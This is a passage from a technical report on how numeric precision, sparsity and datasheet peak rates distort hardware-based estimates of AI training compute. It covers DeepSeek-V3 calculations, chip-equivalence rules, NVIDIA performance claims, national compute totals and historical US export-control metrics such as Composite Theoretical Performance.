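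The petaFLOP is therefore a real hardware limit, but only if the format, sparsity pattern and code all match. The complaint about labeling is still fair, because the hardware guide includes the words "with sparsity" but the product page's headline doesn't.

This customer couldn't have predicted how fast the machine would generate text from a dense figure alone. Nemotron 3 Super uses 12 billion parameters per token, or about 6 gigabytes in NVFP4. The Spark can read 273 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 45 tokens per second for a single user, and the customer reported 19–22. Even at 45 tokens per second, it would perform only about 1.1 trillion operations per second, roughly 0.1% of the advertised petaFLOP.

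## How do precision mistakes distort hardware-based estimates of training compute?

Outsiders often know how many chips a developer used and for how long, but not how fast the chips ran. They therefore estimate training compute by multiplying the chip-time by a peak rate and an assumed utilization. Utilization is a fraction of a particular peak rate, so the peak rate and the utilization have to refer to the same number format.

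Suppose an H100 averages 396 trillion operations per second during training. That is 40% of its BF16 peak and 20% of its FP8 peak:

$$989 \times 0.40 \approx 1{,}979 \times 0.20 \approx 396$$

Multiplying the peak by the utilization for the same format, either FP8 or BF16, gives the right total, whatever format the run used. Multiplying the FP8 peak by the BF16 utilization gives 792 trillion, twice the real figure.

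### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to estimate its training compute by both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. Counting from the model gives

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

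The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips and slower FP64, which NVIDIA made to comply with export controls. It has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks as the H100. In 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, H800s could perform at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the BF16 peak or 1.9 × 10²⁵ at the FP8 peak. The run therefore reached about 35% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak.

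Suppose an outsider knows the chip-hours and the format, but not the parameter or token count. Epoch AI's typical range for utilization is 30–50%, so the outsider assumes 40%. Using the FP8 peak gives an estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.3 times the total calculated from parameters and tokens. Using the BF16 peak gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 15% too high, even though DeepSeek ran most of the arithmetic in FP8.

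The Joint Research Centre study has the same problem. Erben and colleagues tell readers to use the datasheet peak for the training format, and estimate utilization for language models at 20–60%. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the low end is above the total calculated from the model, and the high end is above the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵.

DeepSeek itself later reported utilization against the BF16 peak. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, gave two figures, 43.7% and 38.9%, which differ in how much of attention they count. Together with the calculations above and an estimate in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, that makes five utilization figures for the same run:

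| Utilization | Operations counted | Peak (trillions per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | Parameters and attention between all pairs of tokens | BF16, 989 |
| 39% | Parameters and attention to earlier tokens only | BF16, 989 |
| 35% | Parameters only | BF16, 989 |
| 23% | Parameters only | FP8, 1,500 |
| 17% | Parameters only | FP8, 1,979 |

The 23% comes from Epoch AI, which assumed that DeepSeek used the slower PCIe version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later said the chips were the faster SXM version, which lowers the figure to 17%.

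Epoch AI called its 23% figure "unspectacular" and wrote that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive. The run looks unusually inefficient only when measured against an FP8 peak; it falls within Epoch AI's typical range when measured against the BF16 peak.

A hardware-based estimate can be ambiguous unless the developer reports which peak throughput the utilization refers to. Epoch AI's guide to its database lists only the chip type, number of chips, training time, number format and utilization as enough for an unambiguous estimate. With DeepSeek-V3, a reader who applied the reported 43.7% utilization to the chip's FP8 peak would get 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what DeepSeek's own count implies.

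Strictly speaking, neither peak fits the whole run, because DeepSeek kept attention, the output layer and some smaller steps in BF16 or FP32. The figures from Zhao and colleagues imply that attention took about 30 billion of the 250 billion operations per token, or 12%. If everything else ran in FP8, the highest possible average rate was

$$\frac{1}{0.12/989 + 0.88/1{,}979} \approx 1{,}770 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

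and the run reached about 22% of it. A mixed peak like this is the fairest measure of how well DeepSeek used its chips, but an outsider rarely knows the shares needed to calculate it.

### Converting utilization between formats

If a format has r times the BF16 peak but speeds up training only s times, then

$$\text{utilization in the new format} = \text{BF16 utilization} \times \frac{s}{r}$$

The next table applies this to speedups NVIDIA measured, assuming a BF16 run would have reached 40% utilization. The last column gives the error from keeping 40% for the lower-precision run.

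| Test | Peak ratio (r) | Speedup (s) | Converted utilization | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FP8 on H100 | 2 | 1.30 | 26% | 1.5× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 on H100 | 2 | 1.53 | 31% | 1.3× |
| Llama 3 8B, NVFP4 on Blackwell | 4 | 1.59 | 16% | 2.5× |

The same correction applies between FP8 and FP4. In another NVIDIA test, 128 GB300 chips trained Llama 3.1 405B at 2,103 trillion operations per second each in FP8 and 3,633 trillion in NVFP4. These rates are 42% and 24% of the dense peaks for those formats, respectively. Using the FP8 utilization rate of 42% for the NVFP4 run would overstate its compute by a factor of 1.7.

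Precision explains only part of the overestimate for DeepSeek-V3. If the NVIDIA estimate that Lockwood cites is right and DeepSeek's FP8 recipe was 38% faster than BF16, the same run in BF16 would have reached only about 25% of the BF16 peak. Using the FP8 peak without converting the utilization then accounts for a factor of 1.45. The other factor of 1.6 comes from assuming 40% utilization when this mixture-of-experts model would have reached 25% in BF16, probably because its chips spent so much time exchanging data. The BF16 peak gave a good estimate partly by luck, because the FP8 speedup made up for most of this inefficiency.

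### Common errors and their size

Reading the wrong line of a datasheet can cause larger errors. The table assumes that the estimator gets everything else right.

| Mistake | Chip | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak for a BF16 run | H100 | 2× too high |
| FP4 peak for a BF16 run | GB200 | 4× too high |
| FP4 peak for a BF16 run | GB300 | 6× too high |
| Sparse peak for a dense run in the same format | H100 | 2× too high |
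| Sparse FP4 peak for a dense FP4 run | GB300 | 1.3× too high |
| Sparse FP8 peak for a dense BF16 run | H100 | 4× too high |
| PCIe peak for an SXM chip, FP8 | H800 | 1.3× too low |
| Ordinary FP32 rate for a TF32 run | A100 | 8× too low |
| Ordinary FP32 rate for a BF16 run | H100 | 15× too low |

Errors in peak throughput and utilization multiply in a hardware-based estimate. An outsider who used the H800's sparse FP8 peak and assumed 40% utilization would put DeepSeek-V3 at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 4.6 times the total calculated from the model itself, and it would move the estimate from well below the EU threshold to well above it.

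The last two rows involve the chip's ordinary (vector) cores, which datasheets list separately from its Tensor Cores. The H100's ordinary cores reach 67 trillion operations per second in FP32, while its Tensor Cores reach 989 trillion in BF16. TF32 is easy to miss because its numbers still take up 32 bits in memory, so a developer may describe a run as FP32 even though it used Tensor Cores. Epoch AI found that, compared with ordinary cores in FP32, Tensor Cores averaged about 6 times the speed in TF32, 11 times in FP16 and 13 times in INT8 across many chips.

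Even specialists can mix up sparse and dense peaks. The same Epoch AI analysis describes the H100 as 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, which matches the sparse INT8 peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second. The dense peak gives a ratio of about 30.

### Runs that use different formats in different phases

The two phases of reinforcement learning, generating answers and updating the model, often use different formats. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated answers in FP8 and updated the model in BF16. More recent pipelines use FP8 for both, according to *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026). A developer's statement that it used "FP8 reinforcement learning" therefore doesn't show whether the FP8 or BF16 peak applies to the updates.

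Erben and colleagues recommend using each phase's own precision:

$$\text{training compute} \approx \text{chips} \times \sum_i \text{seconds}_i \times \text{peak}_i \times \text{utilization}_i$$

Each phase also needs its own utilization figure. Qiu and colleagues cite a measurement in which generation took about 80% of each cycle. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if the model trains on each token once, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations.

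Suppose the updates run at 40% of an H100's BF16 peak, or 396 trillion operations per second. Generation must then average about 33 trillion, or 1.7% of the FP8 peak, and the whole run averages about 105 trillion. The table shows what happens when an outsider assumes 40% utilization throughout:

| Peak used | Estimated average rate (trillions per second) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 for both phases | 396 | 3.8× |
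| FP8 for generation, BF16 for updates | 712 | 6.8× |
| FP8 for both phases | 792 | 7.5× |

Using the correct peak for each phase makes the estimate worse than using the BF16 peak for both, because 40% utilization is far too high for generation. Although FP8 doubles the peak, Qiu and colleagues found that it made generation only 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

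### Guessing an unreported format

When a developer doesn't report the number format, estimators guess it from the date and the developer. Epoch AI's older guide recommends assuming FP32 for work before 2019. For large models from companies, it recommends assuming a 16-bit format, because companies have a financial reason to use the fastest format and engineers who can make it work. For smaller projects, it suggests assuming the training software's default. Several PhD students had told Epoch AI that they didn't try to optimize their runs.

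Assuming that companies train in the fastest practical format is less helpful now. In 2020, that format was FP16 on a V100. The fastest format is FP8 on an H100 and FP4 on Blackwell chips, but a company may still prefer BF16 because it is more reliable.

Estimates for small projects can be just as uncertain. MedBERT, a medical AI model, was trained for one week on a single V100, but its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used Tensor Cores. Epoch AI says this could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. At 30% utilization, the V100's Tensor Core peak of 125 trillion operations per second gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a fourfold reduction gives 5.7 × 10¹⁸. The factor of four matches the ratio between the Tensor Core and ordinary FP16 peaks, but the ordinary cores are half as fast in FP32, so the peaks could differ by a factor of eight.

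Epoch AI's database gives such cases confidence labels. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The MedBERT estimate is labeled "Likely".

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 both spread during their first two years, reached half of models by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become standard by around 2028.

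For this analysis, Epoch AI started with 837 notable models released from 2008 to 2025. A script searched technical reports and code for terms such as "fp16" and passed the surrounding text to GPT-4.1, which assigned a number format. This process identified the format of only 272 models. The script made 8 errors on 194 entries that Epoch AI had labeled by hand. The trends were similar in a larger dataset of more than 1,500 models, of which the script identified the format of 570.

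The missing models are a bigger problem than the labeling errors. Developers of recent high-profile models often publish few training details, and Epoch AI notes that early adopters of new formats tend to rank near the top in training compute. The data could therefore understate how quickly frontier developers switch. The 2028 projection also rests on only two past transitions, both to 16-bit formats. NVIDIA has since trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4, so an estimator in late 2026 can't rule out even 4-bit training for a large model on Blackwell chips.

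An estimator who can't tell which format a developer used can calculate a total for each format, using a utilization that fits it. A dense model training on H100s at 40% of the BF16 peak performs 396 trillion operations per second. With the speedups NVIDIA measured, the same run in FP8 would perform about 510 to 610 trillion. The two totals then differ by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, which is less than the factor of 2 between the formats' peak rates.

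### Checking one method against the other

Counting operations from the model avoids the problem, because the formula has no term for precision. For DeepSeek-V3, comparing the hardware estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the formula's 3.3 × 10²⁴ would reveal an error in the hardware estimate. The formula is also fairly accurate. Erben and colleagues report that it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

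They nevertheless prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique, it reveals less about a model's design and data, and a cloud provider could help verify the result. But the model method can assign operations to particular techniques, which matters if a rule excludes some of them. They recommend using each method to check the other.

A 2022 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. It predates large FP8 and FP4 training runs, so it is weak evidence that the methods will agree as closely for newer models.

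The hardware method is harder to apply when jobs share a chip. If a chip trains one model in FP16 while running another in FP8, its utilization reading doesn't separate the two. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format in use and taking its peak throughput. This may overestimate the total, but they prefer that to missing a risky model, and they expect such sharing to be rare in frontier training.

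The advice is tolerable on an H100, where it can at most double the estimate. But the possible error grows with the gap between a chip's fastest and slowest training formats. If a developer used the same chips for BF16 training and FP4 inference, the estimate could reach four times the true value on a GB200, six times on a GB300 and nearly nine times on Rubin. Developers could avoid the problem by running training and inference on separate chips.

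Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators allow a margin of error. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this margin at 30% of the reported estimate. A reported 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 would therefore imply a true value between 5.3 × 10²⁴ and 9.9 × 10²⁴, which excludes the total calculated from the model. A reported 3.8 × 10²⁴, based on the BF16 peak, would imply a range of 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 4.9 × 10²⁴, which includes that total.

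A developer that measures its own utilization should be able to stay within 30% if it uses the matching peak, but it would still have to decide how to count attention. For DeepSeek-V3, including attention between all pairs of tokens gives about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 26% more than the simple formula gives. That difference takes up most of the 30% margin, even without a mistake about precision.

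## What happens to totals and trends when precisions are mixed?

Even when every chip's peak figure is right, the choice of number format can change totals and growth rates and reverse rankings, because lower-precision formats speed up some chips more than others. Analysts therefore have to choose a format before they add up chips or compare generations.

### From the P100 to Rubin

NVIDIA's first computer for deep learning, the DGX-1 of 2016, had eight P100 chips and a peak of 170 trillion operations per second, which TechSpot identifies as an FP16 figure. That is about 21 trillion per chip. The table splits the rise since then into three factors whose product is the headline ratio.

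| Gain over the P100 | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster dense 16-bit arithmetic | 47× | 118× | 188× |
| Shorter formats | 2× (FP8) | 4× (FP4) | 8.75× (FP4) |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 1.43× |
| Headline ratio | 186× | 941× | 2,353× |

Most of the gain is faster 16-bit arithmetic, which comes partly from using more silicon. Each GB200 chip contains two large dies (separate pieces of silicon), so the gain per die is about 59×. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) calculated that the B200's 16-bit rate per unit of silicon area was only 14% higher than the H100's.

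The speedup from the latest chip generation depends heavily on the number format. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in BF16, but 3.5 times as fast in FP8 and dense FP4.

### NVIDIA's thousandfold claims

At a trade show in June 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a chart of a thousandfold performance gain in eight years. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) put the gain from the P100 to Blackwell at 1,053×, then divided by 4 to adjust for the move from FP16 to FP4, which left 263×. The adjusted figure still seems to include sparsity, because 1,053 is Blackwell's sparse FP4 peak of 20,000 trillion operations per second divided by the P100's 19 trillion. Without sparsity, the gain is about 132×. The article also estimated that prices had risen 7.5-fold, so a dollar bought roughly 18 times as much dense 16-bit throughput.

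In its own published breakdowns, NVIDIA attributes much more of the gain to number formats. An NVIDIA blog post, *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), splits a thousandfold gain over a decade into 16× from number formats, 12.5× from complex instructions, 2.5× from manufacturing and 2× from sparsity. In a later lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) raised the total to 5,000× over 12 years, with 32× from formats, 3× from manufacturing, 2× from sparsity and 2× from putting two dies in one package. Complex instructions would account for most of the remaining 13×.

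Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, started from a chip that ran at about 4 trillion operations per second in FP32, so his endpoint is again 20,000 trillion in sparse FP4. His 32× for formats reflects the multiplier's roughly fourfold energy saving each time the bit width is halved, rather than the smaller gain in peak speeds on datasheets. On the GB200, dense FP4 is only 8 times as fast as TF32, which is itself a shortened form of FP32.

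The largest claim, "40 million times more compute in just ten years", comes from a video in NVIDIA's GTC keynote (*Transcript*, 2026). The video gives 170 teraFLOP/s for the DGX-1 and 3.6 exaFLOP/s (3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) for a Rubin rack, a ratio of about 21,000. The rack has nine times as many chips, and its 3.6 exaFLOP/s is a sparse FP4 rate. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio is about 1,700. The keynote doesn't explain the factor of about 1,900 between 21,000 and 40 million.

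Formats can also differ within a performance test. NVIDIA claimed that the GB200 ran a large model 30 times as fast as the H200, but Patel and Nishball point out that the test used FP4 on the GB200 and FP8 on the H200. It also split the model across 64 chips in a way that was poorly suited to the H200.

### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI counts different chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing each chip's peak dense 8-bit rate (FP8 or INT8) by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. By this measure, Google's older TPU v3 is worth 0.06 of an H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 about two-thirds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

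Other rules give different values for the same chips:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit (Epoch AI's rule) | Fastest format, down to 4 bits | Bit-length weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 |

The fourth column compares each chip's highest dense rate with the H100's FP8 rate, because the H100 has no FP4 mode. The TPU v3's value relative to the H100 halves at 8 bits because the H100 runs twice as fast there as in BF16, while the TPU v3 runs no faster. "8-bit" has to mean the faster of FP8 and INT8, since Rubin would count as only 0.13 of an H100 in INT8.

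Some conversions rely on guesses. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that Huawei has not published an INT8 rate for its Ascend 910C, and so assumes twice the FP16 rate. It estimates that Huawei's 2025 production was worth 530,000 H100s, including 460,000 from the 910C. If the 910C were no faster in INT8 than in FP16, the total would be about 300,000.

For NVIDIA, the format matters more than the uncertainty about sales. You and colleagues estimate that the company had shipped 4.3 million H100s and H200s, 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s by October 2025. With the specifications of the GB200 and GB300, those chips equal 10.7 million H100s at 8 bits and 19.5 million when Blackwell's FP4 rates count. Blackwell's share rises from 60% to 78%. (Huang has given a Blackwell total of 6 million, but he counted each die as a GPU, so the number of chips was 3 million.)

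Epoch AI doesn't use the same rule everywhere. Its analysis of chip performance per dollar multiplies operations by bit length and finds that a GB300 bought in late 2025 gave 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 1.76 for a GB200. The GB300 beats the GB200 only because of FP4. At 8 or 16 bits, the two are equally fast but the GB300 costs more, so its figure would fall to about 1.55 and the GB200 would give more performance per dollar.

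Peak 8-bit throughput also does not fully measure what a stock of chips can do. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

### One fleet at three precisions

Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes xAI's Colossus fleet in June 2025 as 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips. The table compares the peak dense throughput of this fleet, in exaFLOP/s, with that of two hypothetical fleets of newer chips. The last column counts chips without FP4 support at their FP8 rate.

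| Fleet | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, June 2025 | 273 | 546 | 696 |
| 100,000 GB300s | 250 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 60,000 Rubins | 240 | 1,050 | 2,100 |

Colossus ranks first at 16 bits, second at 8 bits and last at 4 bits. Its H100s and H200s provide 73% of its throughput at 16 or 8 bits, but 57% in the last column. If the count included only chips with FP4, the fleet's total would be 300 and those 200,000 chips would contribute nothing.

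The choice of precision also affects comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips are counted at FP8, and 49 times as much if they are counted at FP4. China's own chips and the H200 don't support FP4, so only the American total rises much.

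The institute used FP8 for most of its comparisons because frontier companies used it more than FP4. It added that older chips can store a model's weights in FP4 and calculate in FP8, which gives them part of FP4's benefit when running models. The institute's case for FP8 has weakened since December 2025, because NVIDIA has trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4.

### Growth of AI supercomputers

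Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They based their main results on peak dense performance in 16-bit formats, which 92% of the systems they analyzed supported. Using each system's fastest format would have made machines from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers trained in 8 bits then. It would also have extended the shift to shorter formats into their forecasts for 2030.

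They published the alternatives as well. "Fastest format" means the highest rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits.

| Annual growth, 2019 to March 2025 | 16-bit | Fastest format |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, all leading systems | 2.54× | 2.55× |
| Performance per chip, all leading systems | 1.60× | 1.77× |
| Number of chips, all leading systems | 1.60× | 1.46× |
| Performance, leading company-owned systems | 2.69× | 3.00× |

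The figures in the first row are similar across formats because two differences cancel out. The set of leading systems depends on the measure, and the systems chosen by fastest format had faster growth in performance per chip but slower growth in the number of chips.

For company-owned systems, the gap between growth rates of 2.69× and 3.00× compounds to a factor of about two over the period, as much as a chip usually gains from halving the bit length. The confidence intervals overlap, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

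### AI exaflops and the TOP500

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by HPL, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, does most of the arithmetic in lower-precision formats and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. A machine's score on either benchmark is a standard operation count for the problem divided by the time taken, so an operation counts the same regardless of its precision.

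Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 V100s, has a figure for each measure:

| Measure | Precision | Summit (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HPL | 64-bit | 0.149 |
| HPL-MxP | Mixed | 1.41 |
| Theoretical peak | 16-bit | 3.46 |

Summit was therefore an exascale machine by two of the three measures. (Pilz and colleagues print its 16-bit peak as 3.5 × 10¹⁹, but this must be a typo for 3.5 × 10¹⁸, since they also say Colossus, at 2.0 × 10²⁰, was over 50 times as fast.)

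Announcements of "AI exaflops" usually refer to theoretical peaks in even shorter formats. Caulfield's *GTC Wrap-Up* (2024) reports that when Huang introduced the GB200 rack, he said the world had only two or three exaflop machines and called the rack "an exaflop AI system". The exascale machines of the time reached an exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, while the rack's 1.4 exaFLOP/s is a sparse FP4 peak.

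NVIDIA lists the same rack at 2.88 petaFLOP/s in FP64, 1/500 of its sparse FP4 peak, so reaching one exaFLOP/s in FP64 would take about 350 racks even at peak. The GB300 rack has the same sparse FP4 peak but only about 0.1 petaFLOP/s in FP64, so it would take about 10,000 of those racks, or fewer if software emulates 64-bit arithmetic using numbers with fewer bits.

### China's national totals

Chinese officials publish figures for national computing capacity, but not always at the same precision. They reported 280 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2024, including 90 exaFLOP/s of AI capacity, both at FP32. Pilz and colleagues report that the market research firm IDC put the country's capacity that year at 725 exaFLOP/s in FP16.

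By June 2025, officials were giving a figure of 788 exaFLOP/s for AI capacity, which fits the FP16 scale. Treating 90 and 788 as one series would suggest that China's AI capacity had grown almost ninefold in six months, whereas IDC's FP16 total grew by 74% in the whole of 2024.

No fixed factor converts FP32 totals to FP16. An H100's BF16 speed is twice its TF32 speed, but 15 times the FP32 speed of its ordinary cores. If China's chips had the same ratios, 90 exaFLOP/s at FP32 could correspond to between 180 and about 1,300 exaFLOP/s at FP16. IDC's total falls within that range, though it may also cover a different set of machines.

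Comparisons with other countries are uncertain for the same reason. In March 2025, Colossus alone had about 200 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits. That is more than twice China's official AI capacity if we ignore the difference in formats, but only slightly more than a quarter of IDC's total. Pilz and colleagues add that Chinese announcements about individual machines often omit the precision. They found no reliable national totals for other countries, so they added up the 16-bit performance of individual systems instead, which put 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China.

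### Precision's share of training-compute growth

Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or about 1.6 billion-fold over 15 years. During this period, developers moved from FP32 to 16-bit formats, and some then moved to FP8. Epoch AI counts every operation equally in its data, so the trend includes any extra operations that the shorter formats made possible.

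Because growth multiplies, the share due to precision is best measured on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\ln(\text{gain from shorter formats})}{\ln(\text{total growth})}$$

The table gives three estimates of the gain from moving from FP32 to FP8, assuming developers would otherwise have used the same number of chips for the same time.

| Basis for the estimate | Gain | Share of growth | Annual growth without it |
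|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of bit lengths | 4× | 7% | 3.7× |
| Dally's fourfold gain per halving | 16× | 13% | 3.4× |
| H100 in FP8 against its ordinary FP32 cores | 30× | 16% | 3.3× |

The last row overstates the share due to precision because it counts the whole benefit of Tensor Cores as a gain from shorter formats. For a model trained in BF16, the three shares fall to 3%, 7% and 13%. Under all of these estimates, most of the growth came from other sources, such as better chip designs, larger clusters and longer runs.

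A switch to lower precision accounts for a larger share of compute growth over short periods. At 4.1-fold a year, compute grows 69-fold in three years. If developers doubled their speed by switching from BF16 to FP8 in that time, the switch would account for 16% of the growth on a log scale. At the speedups of 1.3 to 1.5 times that NVIDIA measured, it would account for 6–10%. A switch from BF16 to FP4 on GB300s would account for 42% at peak rates, but only 11% at the 1.59-fold speedup NVIDIA measured on B200s.

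Leaving out a precision multiplier barely changes the long-run trend. Even if an FP8 operation contributes only 0.9 times as much to a model as a BF16 one, a 10% discount is negligible beside a billionfold rise in compute. The omission matters more when someone uses the trend to estimate how much hardware developers bought, because switching to FP8 can raise the operation count without any new chips.

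Dally's account of the same growth shows how this can go wrong. He says the compute needed to train a leading model rose 10-million-fold from 2012 to about 2024, and attributes 5,000× to faster GPUs and 2,000× to using more of them. But the 5,000× is for sparse FP4 on Blackwell, and the models at the end of his chart predate training in that format. An H100 in dense BF16 is about 250 times as fast as his 4-trillion-operation starting point. At equal utilization, larger clusters and longer runs would then have to account for a factor of about 40,000, which is 20 times his figure of 2,000.

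## How did export controls weigh word length before AI chips?

Export officials were comparing operations on numbers of different lengths long before AI chips existed. They wanted to keep powerful computers away from certain countries, so they needed a single score for computing power. The United States used three such scores in turn, and each treated word length (an older name for bit length) differently.

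### Bits per second

In the 1980s, export controls rated computers by their Processing Data Rate. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989) describes it as essentially a bit processing rate. It was a weighted sum of the bits in an instruction and the bits in its operand (the number it works on), divided by the time the instruction took. Export limits were therefore in bits per second, and Tech Monitor reported that the limit for China had risen from 285 million to 550 million.

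This was close to bit-length weighting, but the instruction's own bits also counted, so an operation on numbers twice as long scored less than twice as much. The rule also used the shortest operands a computer supported, with a minimum of 16 bits for integers and 30 for floating-point numbers. Lawrence objected that the rule gave no credit for being faster on longer numbers, which matter more in many scientific calculations, and suggested using the highest rate over all operand lengths instead.

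### Composite Theoretical Performance

The next score, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), did take the highest rate. The United States used it for computer exports from August 1991 to April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) The full calculation appears in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List Supplement No. 1 to Part 774 Category 4* (2001):

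1. For each arithmetic unit, find the rate R at which it completes operations of a given length, in millions per second. For floating-point numbers, R is the addition rate or the multiplication rate, whichever is higher. For integers, it is normally a third of the addition rate.
2. Multiply R by a word-length factor, where WL is the length in bits:

$$L = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{WL}{96}$$

3. Repeat this for every word length the unit supports, and keep the highest result.
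4. Add up the units. The fastest counts in full, and others that share its memory count at 0.75.

CTP was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A unit that added and multiplied in the same cycle counted as two units, with the second weighted at 0.75. A 1 GHz processor that completed one 64-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle therefore scored 1,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,750 MTOPS, so each multiply-accumulate counted as 1.75 operations, not two.

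The table compares CTP's word-length factor with bit-length weighting, with a 64-bit operation counted as 1. The last column shows the CTP score of a floating-point unit whose speed doubles each time the word length halves.

| Word length | CTP factor | Bit-length weighting | CTP score if speed doubles with each halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
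| 8 | 0.42 | 0.125 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 6 |

CTP gave short words more weight than bit-length weighting would, because its factor never fell below a third. Under bit-length weighting, the unit in the last column would score 1 at every length. Integers gained much less because only a third of their addition rate counted. Eight 8-bit integer additions scored 1.11, barely more than one 64-bit floating-point operation.

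Under the regulation, a floating-point number's word length included its exponent. If an operation combined numbers of different lengths, the longer length applied, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation would be an 8-bit operation.

The score probably gave short words generous weight because it had to cover many kinds of machine. The same control list included signal processors, image-enhancement equipment and logic processors, and a score based only on long floating-point numbers would have missed some of them. For special processors that used none of the listed arithmetic or logic operations, the regulation multiplied the rate by WL/64, which is exactly bit-length weighting.

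Before CTP took effect, Bell, chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, warned in *If you like pointless exercises* that a machine doing fast logical operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one doing 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the 2001 formula, a processor limited to simple logic would need six 16-bit operations to match one 64-bit floating-point operation. Whether that ratio gives logical operations too much credit depends on which uses officials are worried about. Bell's examples of uses were weapons calculations, real-time control and decryption, and decryption relies heavily on logical operations.

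Bell thought the old Processing Data Rate was adequate because it was close to manufacturers' advertised speeds and a test program could check it. For a new rule, he preferred benchmarks such as Linpack, which measure how fast a computer runs real calculations. Industry representatives later told Congress's audit agency, GAO, that manufacturers would never agree on a benchmark and that designers could get around any benchmark officials chose.

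### What went wrong with CTP

Computers improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the limits, as they would have with any fixed threshold, however well it weighed word length. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised the threshold for a "supercomputer" from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that ten years later, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. GAO calculated in *Export Controls* (2002) that the licensing threshold had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993, to 190,000 MTOPS.

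GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that experts considered MTOPS "outdated and invalid". The score ignored memory speed and the links between processors. Buyers could connect computers that needed no license into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, even though exporting a single computer above 28,000 MTOPS to China or Russia required a license.

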